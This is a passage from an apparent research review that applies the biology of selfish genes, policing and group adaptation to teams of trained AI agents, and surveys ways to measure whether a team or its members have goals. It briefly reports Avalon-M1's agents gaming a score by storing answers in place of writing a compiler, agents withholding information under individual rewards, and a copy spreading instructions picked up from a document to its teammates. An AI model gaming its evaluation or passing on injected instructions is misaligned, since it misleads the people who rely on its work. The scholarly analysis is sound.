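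*Consequences of drive on the evolution of genomes and species* describes some drivers that cheat by killing rival sperm and others that cheat by ending up more often in the cells that become working gametes. In fruit flies, a group of genes called *Segregation Distorter* kills sperm that carry a vulnerable version of the other chromosome. This lowers fertility, which harms the rest of the genome, so selection favours genes that suppress the killing. *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (Chang, Handler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 90 strains of fruit fly and found that such suppressors were widespread.

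Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, modelled the contest between selfish genes and their suppressors. The more a selfish gene harmed the animal, the more likely suppressors were to evolve and the faster they spread, so the majority of genes generally prevailed. But suppression can fail, and *Ancient gene drives* discusses drivers that may have persisted for hundreds of thousands of years.

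Worker policing, in which honeybee workers eat the male eggs that other workers lay, limits cheating between whole animals. A worker's relatedness to a brother is 0.25. Her relatedness to a sister's son is 0.375 if the queen mated once, 0.25 if twice and 0.15 if ten times. Workers therefore pass on more of their genes by replacing nephews with brothers if the queen has mated with more than two males. Frank notes that worker-produced males are rare in species whose queens mate many times and sometimes common where queens mate only once.

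Policing does not end every conflict. Workers in some social bees and wasps kill their mother, which Bourke links to conflict over who produces the males. Nothing equivalent happens in a body, because its cells are clones and gain nothing by destroying the germline early.

Bourke adds that clonality kept the first multicellular bodies free of conflict only because their ancestors had already controlled older conflicts. Those ancestors could suppress meiotic drivers and DNA that copies itself around the genome. They also inherited mitochondria from only one parent, which kept unrelated mitochondria from competing inside one cell.

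### Whether policing evolved for the group

Gardner and Grafen argue that policing cannot be a group adaptation, even though it looks as if it exists for the good of the colony. Their definition of group adaptation requires selection within the group to have almost stopped, and policing helps to stop it, so they regard policing as "a cause, rather than a consequence, of group adaptation". In their account, honeybee workers police because they pass on more of their genes by raising brothers than nephews, whether or not the colony benefits.

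Sober and Wilson reply that groups can compete with one another long before they become superorganisms. Suppose an animal reduces its own fitness by punishing cheats, and its whole group benefits. The animal does worse than groupmates who leave the punishing to others, so selection within the group disfavors punishment. If punishment nevertheless becomes almost universal, selection between groups must have been responsible, so Sober and Wilson call punishment a group adaptation.

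A model by Frank shows when costly policing can begin to spread. An individual's fitness is

$$w = (1 - ca - dz)\left[\bar{a} + (1-\bar{a})\frac{z}{\bar{z}}\right]\big[1 - (1-\bar{a})\bar{z}\big].$$

Here $a$ is how much the individual invests in policing, $z$ is how hard it competes with its groupmates, and $c$ and $d$ set how much policing and competing, respectively, reduce its fitness. Bars mark the group's averages. The first factor is what remains after those reductions, the second is the individual's share of the group's resources, and the third is the group's productivity, which competition reduces unless policing prevents it.

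If competing has no direct cost and nobody polices, competition settles at $1 - r$, where $r$ is an individual's relatedness to its group, counting itself. Policing then begins to spread if

$$r < 1 - c.$$

In a group of ten unrelated animals, each animal makes up a tenth of the group, so $r$ is 0.1. Without policing, the group achieves only a tenth of its potential, and policing can spread even if it greatly reduces the fitness of the animals that do it. In a clonal group, $r$ is 1 and there is no competition to suppress, so policing cannot spread if it reduces fitness at all.

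Sober and Wilson also objected that if policing must come before any group adaptation, its origin is left to luck. Clarke answers that kin selection within the group can explain how policing originates. Workers are in conflict over whose sons the colony raises, and this conflict leads to policing, which then suppresses the conflict.

A team reward is not a group adaptation under either definition, because engineers wrote it and it did not arise through selection among teams. The peer review that became more common in Avalon-M1's teams is a better candidate. The training updates compared only whole teams, so peer review would meet both definitions if it spread because it helped teams succeed, setting aside the difference between training and natural selection.

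### Protections that engineers supply

Engineers who train a team with shared weights and a team reward supply rough equivalents of the single-cell start, fair meiosis and the separate germline, and they usually see no need for policing.

| Protection in organisms | Rough equivalent in a trained team | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Single-cell start | Every member receives the same weights after each update | Tuning the members separately |
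| Fair meiosis | Every member receives the same reward | Adding individual rewards |
| Early separation of the germline | Members cannot alter the stored weights while they work | Letting each member update its own weights on the job |
| Worker policing | Usually none | Does not apply |

The engineered protection is stronger in one respect. An animal's lineage passes through a single cell once per generation, and its cells accumulate mutations in between. The copies that Jha and colleagues trained returned to identical weights after each of 200 updates, so none could keep a change that the others lacked.

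Shared weights do not prevent errors that resemble meiotic drive, in which a gene spreads for a reason other than its benefit to the whole animal. In ReMA, a method for training pairs of language-model agents, a bias towards short conversations helped nearly blank turns become common. But neither agent gained at the other's expense, so the problem was a flaw in the scoring rather than a conflict between them.

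Biology also has cases in which an outsider keeps a group uniform. Frank describes ants that grow fungus for food, with a single strain in each colony. When researchers gave ants fungus from their own colony or from others, the ants always tended their own but chewed up some of the foreign strains. Different strains may compete when they grow together, which could reduce the crop. Engineers resemble the ants because they keep the team uniform for their own purposes and the team needs no policing of its own.

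### What happens when the protections lapse

Engineers may later tune the members of a team separately, for example by training one copy of a network on programming and another on sales. If each copy learned only from its own results, we would expect it to stop giving help that benefits only its teammates. Evidence from other systems supports this. Most of the amoeba populations that grew from one clone evolved cheats, and Waibel's robots changed their preferences after the scoring changed. In Jha and colleagues' work, copies began to withhold information under individual rewards even though their weights stayed identical. But neither Jha and colleagues nor Zarov and colleagues split a trained network into separately tuned copies and then reunited them, so for such teams this remains an inference.

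Copies tuned separately might coordinate badly even if they all still learned from a team reward and so had no conflict of interest. Two copies that practised with different partners could develop incompatible signals, as separately trained Hanabi players did. Giving all the copies the same weights again would restore shared signals, but it could also erase what each had learned.

The evidence on separate payoffs is more direct, since Avalon-M1's agents responded to the payoffs in their instructions despite having identical weights. Bourke's distinction between potential and actual conflict helps explain why language models may be especially sensitive to payoffs. In a colony whose queen has mated with several males, workers would pass on more of their genes by raising full sisters rather than half-sisters as new queens. This potential conflict does not become actual because the workers cannot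 tell the two apart. A language model can lose this protection by reading a description of its payoffs.

Members also gather different contexts as they work. Hayler and colleagues showed that this can matter even between copies, because GPT-5.2 did not reliably agree on a signal with a partner it knew to be a copy of itself. That was poor coordination, and it is less clear whether different contexts can create lasting conflict in a team with one reward. One copy might read a document that redirects it to another task, and its messages might then redirect its teammates. This would resemble a transmissible cancer more than an ordinary one, because the change would pass between members. Unlike a mutation, it would disappear when someone cleared the members' contexts, unless engineers had already trained on the results.

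Frank's result for clones suggests that training a team with shared weights and a team reward does not favour defences against cheating members. Defences against mistakes are still useful, since a teammate's error lowers everyone's reward. Peer review in Avalon-M1 could have spread for this reason. Checking work might also catch a member pursuing a different goal, but nobody has tested how well it would do so.

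A policed group has a different weakness. In Frank's model, members under strong policing can evolve to compete very hard, because policing cancels most of the effect. If the policing stopped, their competition would ruin the group. A team that has always had equal rewards would not learn to compete this way during training, but a language model may already know how to compete because it has learned from human writing.

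Twyman and Gardner note that disputes between queens and workers over the ratio of males to females can impair other colony traits, including some on which their interests agree. By analogy, an individual bonus for one task could harm a team's performance on others, particularly if all the team's behaviour depends on the same weights, though this too is an inference.

### Why a team is not yet an evolving unit

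To undergo an evolutionary transition, teams of aligned members would also have to differ from one another, reproduce and pass on their differences. Ordinary training does not meet these conditions. Jha and colleagues' program compared eight teams on each problem, but all eight ran on the same weights and none left successors. The program used their results to adjust a single network.

Rainey describes current AI systems as showing "persistence without descent". Developers repeatedly retrain a system and keep the improvements, so it accumulates changes without having offspring. Rainey compares this with Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit traits their parents acquired during life.

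*Population-based training*, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, comes closer to evolution by selection. Engineers train many networks side by side and periodically replace the worst with altered copies of the best. Suppose 20 networks each run a team of four robots. After every thousand searches, the program deletes the five networks whose teams did worst, copies the five whose teams did best, and randomly changes each copy's learning rate, which sets how much the network changes in each update. The teams differ, their successors inherit the differences, and some teams leave more successors than others. Waibel's clonal robot teams had already met these three conditions when selection acted on whole teams.

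The outcome depends largely on what the program copies. If the four robots have separate networks and the program copies each according to its own score, selection acts between the robots and can favour those that exploit their teammates. Even if the program uses team scores, it can break up a combination that worked by moving the winning robots into new teams. A team's signalling code, for example, helps a robot little if its new partners use a different one. To pass on such a code reliably, the program has to copy the whole team together.

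Population-based training also leaves reproduction to the program. This may not disqualify the teams, since biologists have proposed that the first groups of cells also reproduced with outside help. *Design for an Individual* (2022), by Watson, Levin and Buckley, describes this proposal, called *ecological scaffolding*. Microbes might live in mats around the stems of water reeds, and some mats might survive and colonize new stems more often than others. Selection between mats would then favour microbes that cooperate, and later microbes that keep the group together without the reeds. The training program provides something like the reeds, but in my example nothing favours a team that could arrange its own copying, so there is no reason to expect teams to become able to reproduce without the program.

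The main proposal of *Design for an Individual* is that evolutionary transitions are equivalent to deep learning. A neural network learns by changing the connections between simple units until together they compute something that none could compute alone. Watson, Levin and Buckley suggest that natural selection can organize the relationships between living units in a similar way. They are particularly interested in results that depend on a combination of units and cannot be worked out by adding up separate contributions. For example, a lamp with two switches might light only when exactly one is up, so the position of one switch is not enough to determine whether the lamp is on. The game in which two members succeed only by choosing different actions has the same structure.

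Watson, Levin and Buckley also argue that relatedness explains why cells cooperate once they live among relatives, but not how they came to live among relatives. Shared weights similarly do not explain how the members of a trained team came together. Engineers grouped them, whereas a biological theory has to explain the grouping without a designer. Trained teams are therefore only weak evidence for their proposal, which seeks to explain how organization can arise without central control or an external teacher. These teams show that learning can organize relationships between members, but they learn from an external score, and one central program usually trains them.

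### Agents that create their own helpers

Most theories of evolutionary transitions start with separate organisms that join or stay together. An agent that creates its own helpers starts differently, because the helpers never existed independently. Rainey uses the term *autogenic transition* for a case in which a lineage produces a new component that its offspring then inherit, so that selection can act on the combination.

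Much of what a lineage produces never leads to a transition in individuality. A duplicated gene remains part of the same organism, and tools and language can change human evolution without creating a new kind of individual. Transmissible cancers instead become separate lineages that harm their hosts. Rainey also describes experiments in which mutant microbes that exploited a group could, under the right conditions, found new groups, taking over the role of a germline.

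Rainey applies the idea to people and AI systems. If every child received an AI system derived from those their parents had used, selection could act on combinations of human and machine. Applying it to agents and their helpers goes beyond Rainey's argument, but the resemblance is close. Avalon-M1's chief executive creates specialists by writing their job descriptions, and Kimi K2.5's orchestrator creates subagents.

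These helpers disappear when the task ends, but their specializations can still be inherited. A new team running on Avalon-M1's weights can produce the same kinds of specialist again, much as an animal's egg contains no liver cells but carries the genes from which a new body can make them. The team as a whole does not reproduce, because engineers decide when to start a new team and which weights it will use. An agent would come closer to Rainey's conditions if it launched successors that inherited its way of building a team, and if agents with more successful teams left more successors.

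## Arguments and measures: whether the team or its members have the goal

A team of robots that reliably finds injured people behaves as if it had the goal of finding them. The goal could belong to the team, to each robot, to the one network that all the robots run, or only to the people who built them. A successful search is consistent with all four answers, so choosing between them requires both an account of what it takes to have a goal and experiments for which the answers predict different results.

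### Four answers

The argument that the team itself has the goal starts from corporations. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes a corporation as an agent in its own right and not just the sum of its members' agency. A firm can keep pursuing a contract after everyone who signed it has left. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that groups of AI agents could likewise have beliefs and motives distinct from their members', even if all the members were copies of one agent. The best evidence from trained teams comes from cross-play in Hanabi, which showed that some players' competence belonged to the pairing and not to either partner.

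But a group can produce an orderly result without group-level control of its members. Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno (2019), in *Revising the Superorganism*, describe robots that sorted two kinds of frisbee by following a few rules about when to pick one up. After several hours, most of one kind lay in a single cluster, although no robot had a plan for making one. Most biologists explain insect colonies in a similar way, but Canciani and colleagues argue that honeybee colonies also regulate their members from above, and that in such cases one can say the colony is in control. By this standard, the goal more plausibly belongs to the team if something at team level redirects members when the search requires it.

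If each member has the goal, no further agent is needed to explain what the team does. Four neighbours can all want to find a lost child without forming a fifth agent that wants it. This view also explains how Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 could pursue the same 10 points and still misread each other's signals. However, it needs evidence about every member, because a robot that only follows the rule "enter the nearest closed room" may help the search without having the goal.

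A third possibility is that the shared policy is one agent acting in several places, like a chess player facing four opponents at once. All the robots' experience is used to train the same weights, and any change to those weights affects every robot. *Emergence of Pragmatics from Referential Game between Theory of Mind Agents* (2020) similarly describes the central decision-maker in BAD, a method for cooperative games, as a "super-agent" that controls all the others. But a chess player remembers all four boards, whereas a robot knows only what it has observed or been told. This view also cannot apply to teams whose members have separate networks.

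Finally, the team may be only an instrument of its developers. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) states that no existing software agent sets its own goals without an overall goal that its developers determined in advance. But an employee can adopt a goal that an employer set, so the origin of a team's goal does not show that the team lacks it. Teams can also pursue results that their designers did not want. When Avalon-M1's agents stored answers in a table instead of writing a proper compiler, the score explained their behaviour better than the designers' intentions did.

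### Unity, group judgments and "we"

Samir Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) argues that biologists can treat an organism as an agent only if it has *unity of purpose*, meaning that its traits work towards one overall goal and not against each other. Woodford's *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* (2016) describes the related view that an organism's parts become integrated around the single aim of reproductive success. Gardner and Grafen extend this idea to groups by treating the group as a maximizing agent.

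When a team learns only from a team reward, its members have no conflicting rewards. Penalizing each member for its own battery use introduces a conflict. But unity of purpose does not establish whether the team or its members have the goal, because a single robot is also unified if its camera, wheels and memory all serve the search.

Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) offers a more demanding test. As *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) summarizes it, a group is an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both. List and Pettit also argue that a group's attitudes cannot always be a simple function of its members' attitudes, such as the majority view on each question.

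| Robot | Are the stairs safe? | Is the person upstairs? | Should we go up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers are inconsistent, even though each robot's own answers are consistent. The team can avoid this by voting only on the first two questions and using the results to decide whether to go upstairs. It then goes upstairs, although most of its members think it should not. Its decision still depends on its members' views, but only their views on the first two questions.

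Four robots that never communicate during a search have no obvious place to store such a judgment. Avalon-M1's teams could store one, because they have shared files and a chief executive. To meet List and Pettit's standard, a team would also have to notice when its stored judgments conflicted and revise them.

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold developed a theory of *team reasoning*, which distinguishes "what should I do?" from "what should we do?" The difference matters even when two members have identical payoffs. In the A/B game, each member earns 10 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. If a member thinks its partner will choose A with probability $q$, it expects $10q$ from A and $6(1-q)$ from B, so it should choose A only if $q$ is above 0.375.

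A member cannot work out $q$ from the payoffs. What each member should do depends on what it expects of the other, so if both expect B, B is the right answer to each member's question "what should I do?" A member that asks "what should we do?" compares pairs of actions, sees that both choosing A is best, and chooses A. Identical payoffs ensure that the members agree 10 is better than 6, but not that they reason about the pair.

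Choosing A is weak evidence of team reasoning, because A is also the better choice against a partner who picks at random. The Climb Game is a better test, because a member that expected random play would avoid the action that can earn the most. A team reasoner would choose that action if it trusted its partner to reason the same way. A network that had trained on the game might choose the action only because training had reinforced it, so the test should use a new game.

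### Changing how the world works

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse on ice with a square on either side. The mouse slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time, and going left 30%. If an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left 90% of the time, these figures swap, and a mouse that learns of the change should start going left.

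The experimenter then cuts causal links to find out what the mouse is adapting for. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, it should stop responding to where the cheese is. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it should stop responding to changes in the ice. The mouse responds to the cheese for its own sake, and to the ice only because the ice affects whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm uses a full set of such experiments to identify which variables are decisions, which are goals, and which decisions belong to the same agent.

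The algorithm's last step groups decisions by the goals they serve, so it merges a human and a robot with the same goal into one agent. Kenton and colleagues call this result incorrect and hope to fix it. The algorithm would also count four robots with a team reward as one agent, even if they coordinated badly and never communicated. The method can show that the team reward guides the robots' behaviour, but the number of agents it finds follows from its grouping rule.

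The result also depends on whether the experimenter counts the training process as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat is not an agent, because it would keep doing the same thing if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. They count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently for such a heater. They draw the same distinction between a trained policy, which is generally fixed, and the training process. This distinction supports the view that the team is an instrument, at least for simple robots. A language model may be different, because it can change its plan when someone tells it that the world has changed.

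Jørgensen and colleagues built on this work to ask when several agents can be described as one. Their condition is roughly

$$P\big(\tau(V)\mid \text{change } y\big) = P\big(V^{*}\mid \text{change } \omega(y)\big).$$

Here $V$ is what happens in the detailed model of the members, and $\tau$ summarizes it at team level. $V^{*}$ is what happens in a simpler model with the team as one agent, and $\omega$ translates a change to the members into a change to that agent. The single-agent description is valid if it predicts the same results as the detailed one when nothing is changed and after every change the experimenter considers.

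The researchers tested an approximate version in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. The citizens of each country voted on how much pollution to allow, and the researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might. They then predicted the outcomes by treating each country as one agent with its own goal, and compared the errors with those they got by assuming that nothing changed.

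| How each country decides | Reduction in error from treating it as one agent |
|---|---|
| A voting scheme with payments (VCG) | 95.0% |
| The median vote | 88.6% |
| One citizen, chosen at random, decides | −9.3% |

How a group combines its members' preferences can determine whether it is useful to treat the group as one agent. An engineer could test this with a team of robots by changing what individual robots can do or know, and checking whether a model that assigns the team a single goal predicts what happens.

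The method allows both the team and its members to have goals. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that an actor and its critic, which have different objectives, can also be described as one agent maximizing reward. They also prove that, under certain technical conditions, a group cannot be an agent except in a trivial sense if no member's policy responds to changes elsewhere.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

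MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, introduced a measure with degrees, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. It asks how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{*}}\, \mathrm{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_D \Big(\log \pi^{*}(D\mid o_D) - \log\tfrac{1}{n_D}\Big)\Big].$$

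Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $D$ is a decision with $n_D$ options, and $o_D$ is the information available to the system at that decision. Each candidate policy $\pi^{*}$ is as random as possible for a given level of success at the goal $U$, and the measure uses the candidate that best predicts the system's decisions.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best candidate also does so 80% of the time. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choices is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

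In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues found that the score fell as they made an agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, even though the agent still behaved optimally, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. Similarly, a search team's success would be little evidence of a goal in a building where almost any route leads to the person.

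The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so a team of four can outscore one robot just by making more choices. A fair comparison has to allow for this. Even then, the members and the pair can score differently, as the A/B game shows. Suppose both members always choose B. Each is making the best possible choice given what its partner does, so each gets the maximum score of 0.69. Treated as one decision-maker with four options, the pair scores only about 0.11 out of a possible 1.39, because both choosing A would have earned more. If both always choose A, the members and the pair all get their maximum scores.

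A gap between the two levels can reveal a person-by-person optimum that is not a team optimum. But when a team performs perfectly, the measure cannot distinguish a goal that belongs to the team from one that belongs to its members.

Scoring one member also requires assumptions about the others. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, illustrate this with two mice that can see each other move. If one mouse heads away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse's best move depends on which is true. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that measuring goals in such cases quickly becomes intractable, and that researchers must assume in advance whether the mice are cooperating or competing. But whether the members of a trained team are cooperating or competing is part of what the researcher wants to find out.

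An agent that has a goal can still fail for lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what its abilities would allow. Full use of those abilities scores 1 and random performance scores 0. In a study by He and colleagues, four agents answered 20% of questions when they organized themselves and 86% when instructions divided the documents among them. If 86% is what they were capable of and guessing would score nothing, the self-organized team gets about 0.23. Each agent may still have been trying hard, so a low team score can reflect poor coordination among members that all have the goal.

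### Testing whether a group is more than an aggregate

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested groups of ten copies of a language model. Each copy proposes a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The copies cannot communicate and are not told how many of them there are. The only feedback is whether the total was too high or too low. If they all respond the same way, the total swings above and below the target, so they need to respond differently from one another.

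One of Riedl's measures is

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}).$$

$V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, and $X_{k,t}$ is how far member $k$'s number was from an equal share of the target. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. $S$ is positive if the group's error predicts the next error better than the members' separate contributions do when added up.

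*Synergy* is information available only from several parts together. If the switches of the two-switch lamp are set at random, neither alone provides any information about the light, but together they provide one bit. *Redundancy*, the opposite case, occurs when several parts provide the same information. It lowers $S$ because that information is counted more than once, so Riedl also measured synergy between pairs and checked how well groups of three predicted the next error.

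Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first explained only the game, the second also gave each agent a personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what the others might do. $S$ was above zero with all three prompts after correction for bias. About 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual significance threshold, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, so the evidence comes from pooling the groups. Groups of three agents predicted the next error significantly better than chance only with the third prompt. Riedl concludes that this prompt turned a collection of individuals into an integrated group.

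The more integrated groups did not succeed significantly more often. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but the combination did. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) concludes from this that performance improves only when both are present. That conclusion is too strong, because the result is a correlation within one game, and the third prompt's estimated benefit through greater synergy fell just short of significance.

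Riedl's test already applies to a team, but it measures organization, not goals. Riedl warns that synergy also arises in very simple systems and does not imply sophisticated thought. Conversely, four robots pushing a car in the same direction may share a goal but show mostly redundancy. Riedl's results are still evidence against the idea that shared weights are enough to make a single agent. The agents had identical weights with all three prompts, but by Riedl's measure they became an integrated group with only one of the prompts.

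### Experiments that could separate the answers

No single measure distinguishes between all the answers, so researchers would learn more by disturbing a trained team and observing how both the team and its members respond. The table gives the result that would favour each answer.

| Change | The team has the goal | Each member has the goal | The shared policy is one agent | Only the designer has the goal |
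|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a member | The team reorganizes around the newcomer | The removed member pursues the goal elsewhere | A new copy takes over smoothly, but a different network does not | Nothing adjusts before retraining |
| Split the payoffs | The team holds members to the common result | Each member still seeks that result, even without enforcement | Copies make sacrifices for one another, but not for outsiders | Behaviour follows the old training |
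| Cut communication | Joint pursuit of the goal breaks down | Each member continues alone and tries to restore contact | Copies stay coordinated by predicting one another | Members repeat routines that no longer help |
| Block the usual route | Members find a new joint plan | Each member looks for its own way round | All copies switch to the same plan without discussion | Members keep trying the blocked route |

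Suppose the robots usually lift debris with a jack that one robot can operate, and an experimenter removes the jack. Two robots can still lift the debris together, but neither can alone. If they work out how to do this without having practised it, they have found a new route to the goal that required them to change their behaviour together. If each tries to lift alone and then looks for another way in, the members seem to have the goal but the team does not. Repeating the test with unfamiliar obstacles would make it less likely that a stored rule explains their success.

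A replacement member may fail only because it uses a different signalling code, so the experimenter should give the team time to adapt, without updating any weights. A team may also do worse without communication because its members lack information. Before stopping communication, the experimenter could let every member learn the same facts, so that any drop in performance reflects lost coordination.

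Splitting the payoffs is hardest to interpret in language models, which may treat a description of their payoffs as an instruction about what to pursue. Changing only the training reward avoids this problem but can give the members new goals. If members abandon the common result as soon as their payoffs diverge, they may never have had it as a goal, only separate goals that coincided. Avalon-M1's agents did this in some games. Their behavior and GPT-5.2's failure to agree on a signal with its own copy both count against the idea that copies automatically act as one agent.

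The results need not all support the same answer. A team might reorganize itself when a door is locked but stop coordinating when its radio fails. In that case, the team would have the goal only while its members could communicate.

### Is agency only a useful description?

One could object that there is no fact for these experiments to discover, because "goal" is just a convenient word for predicting behaviour. Woodford distinguishes three views of such language in biology: it is a mistake, it is useful but not literally true, or it truly describes organisms that natural selection has given real purposes. Woodford thinks the second is probably the most common view among philosophers of biology. MacDermott and colleagues base their measure on a similar idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does.

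Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because such a measure shows only how well a chosen model fits. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. Kenton and colleagues accept part of this point, since their method can label a variable as a goal or a decision depending on which other variables the researcher includes. Jørgensen and colleagues note that if any goal is allowed, anything can be described as an agent pursuing a score that never changes, although this description predicts nothing.

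One reply is that the observer does not decide whether a description is useful. Treating countries as single agents worked well when the median vote decided what a country did, but made predictions worse when a random citizen decided. An engineer who must predict what a team will do after losing a member can likewise be wrong about whether the team has a goal of its own. If treating the team as having a goal gives predictions that hold across many changes that nobody used to build the model, that description has captured something about how the team works.

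A realist could reply that a system's history gives it a purpose. On the third view Woodford describes, an organism's traits are for reproduction because selection preserved them for that effect. Similarly, a robot's habit of checking closed rooms may be for finding people because training strengthened the habit when it helped the robot find them. But the robot would have the same history even if it could no longer adapt, so this kind of purpose does not show that the robot is now pursuing a goal.

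The objection is strongest when a model of the team and a model of its members both predict every result, as with the actor and critic, because no experiment can then show that only one of them is right. It also remains unclear how finely to specify the goal. The robots may be looking for injured people, or for anything warm and the size of a person. An experimenter can test which by putting a heated dummy in the building, but only after thinking of the difference.
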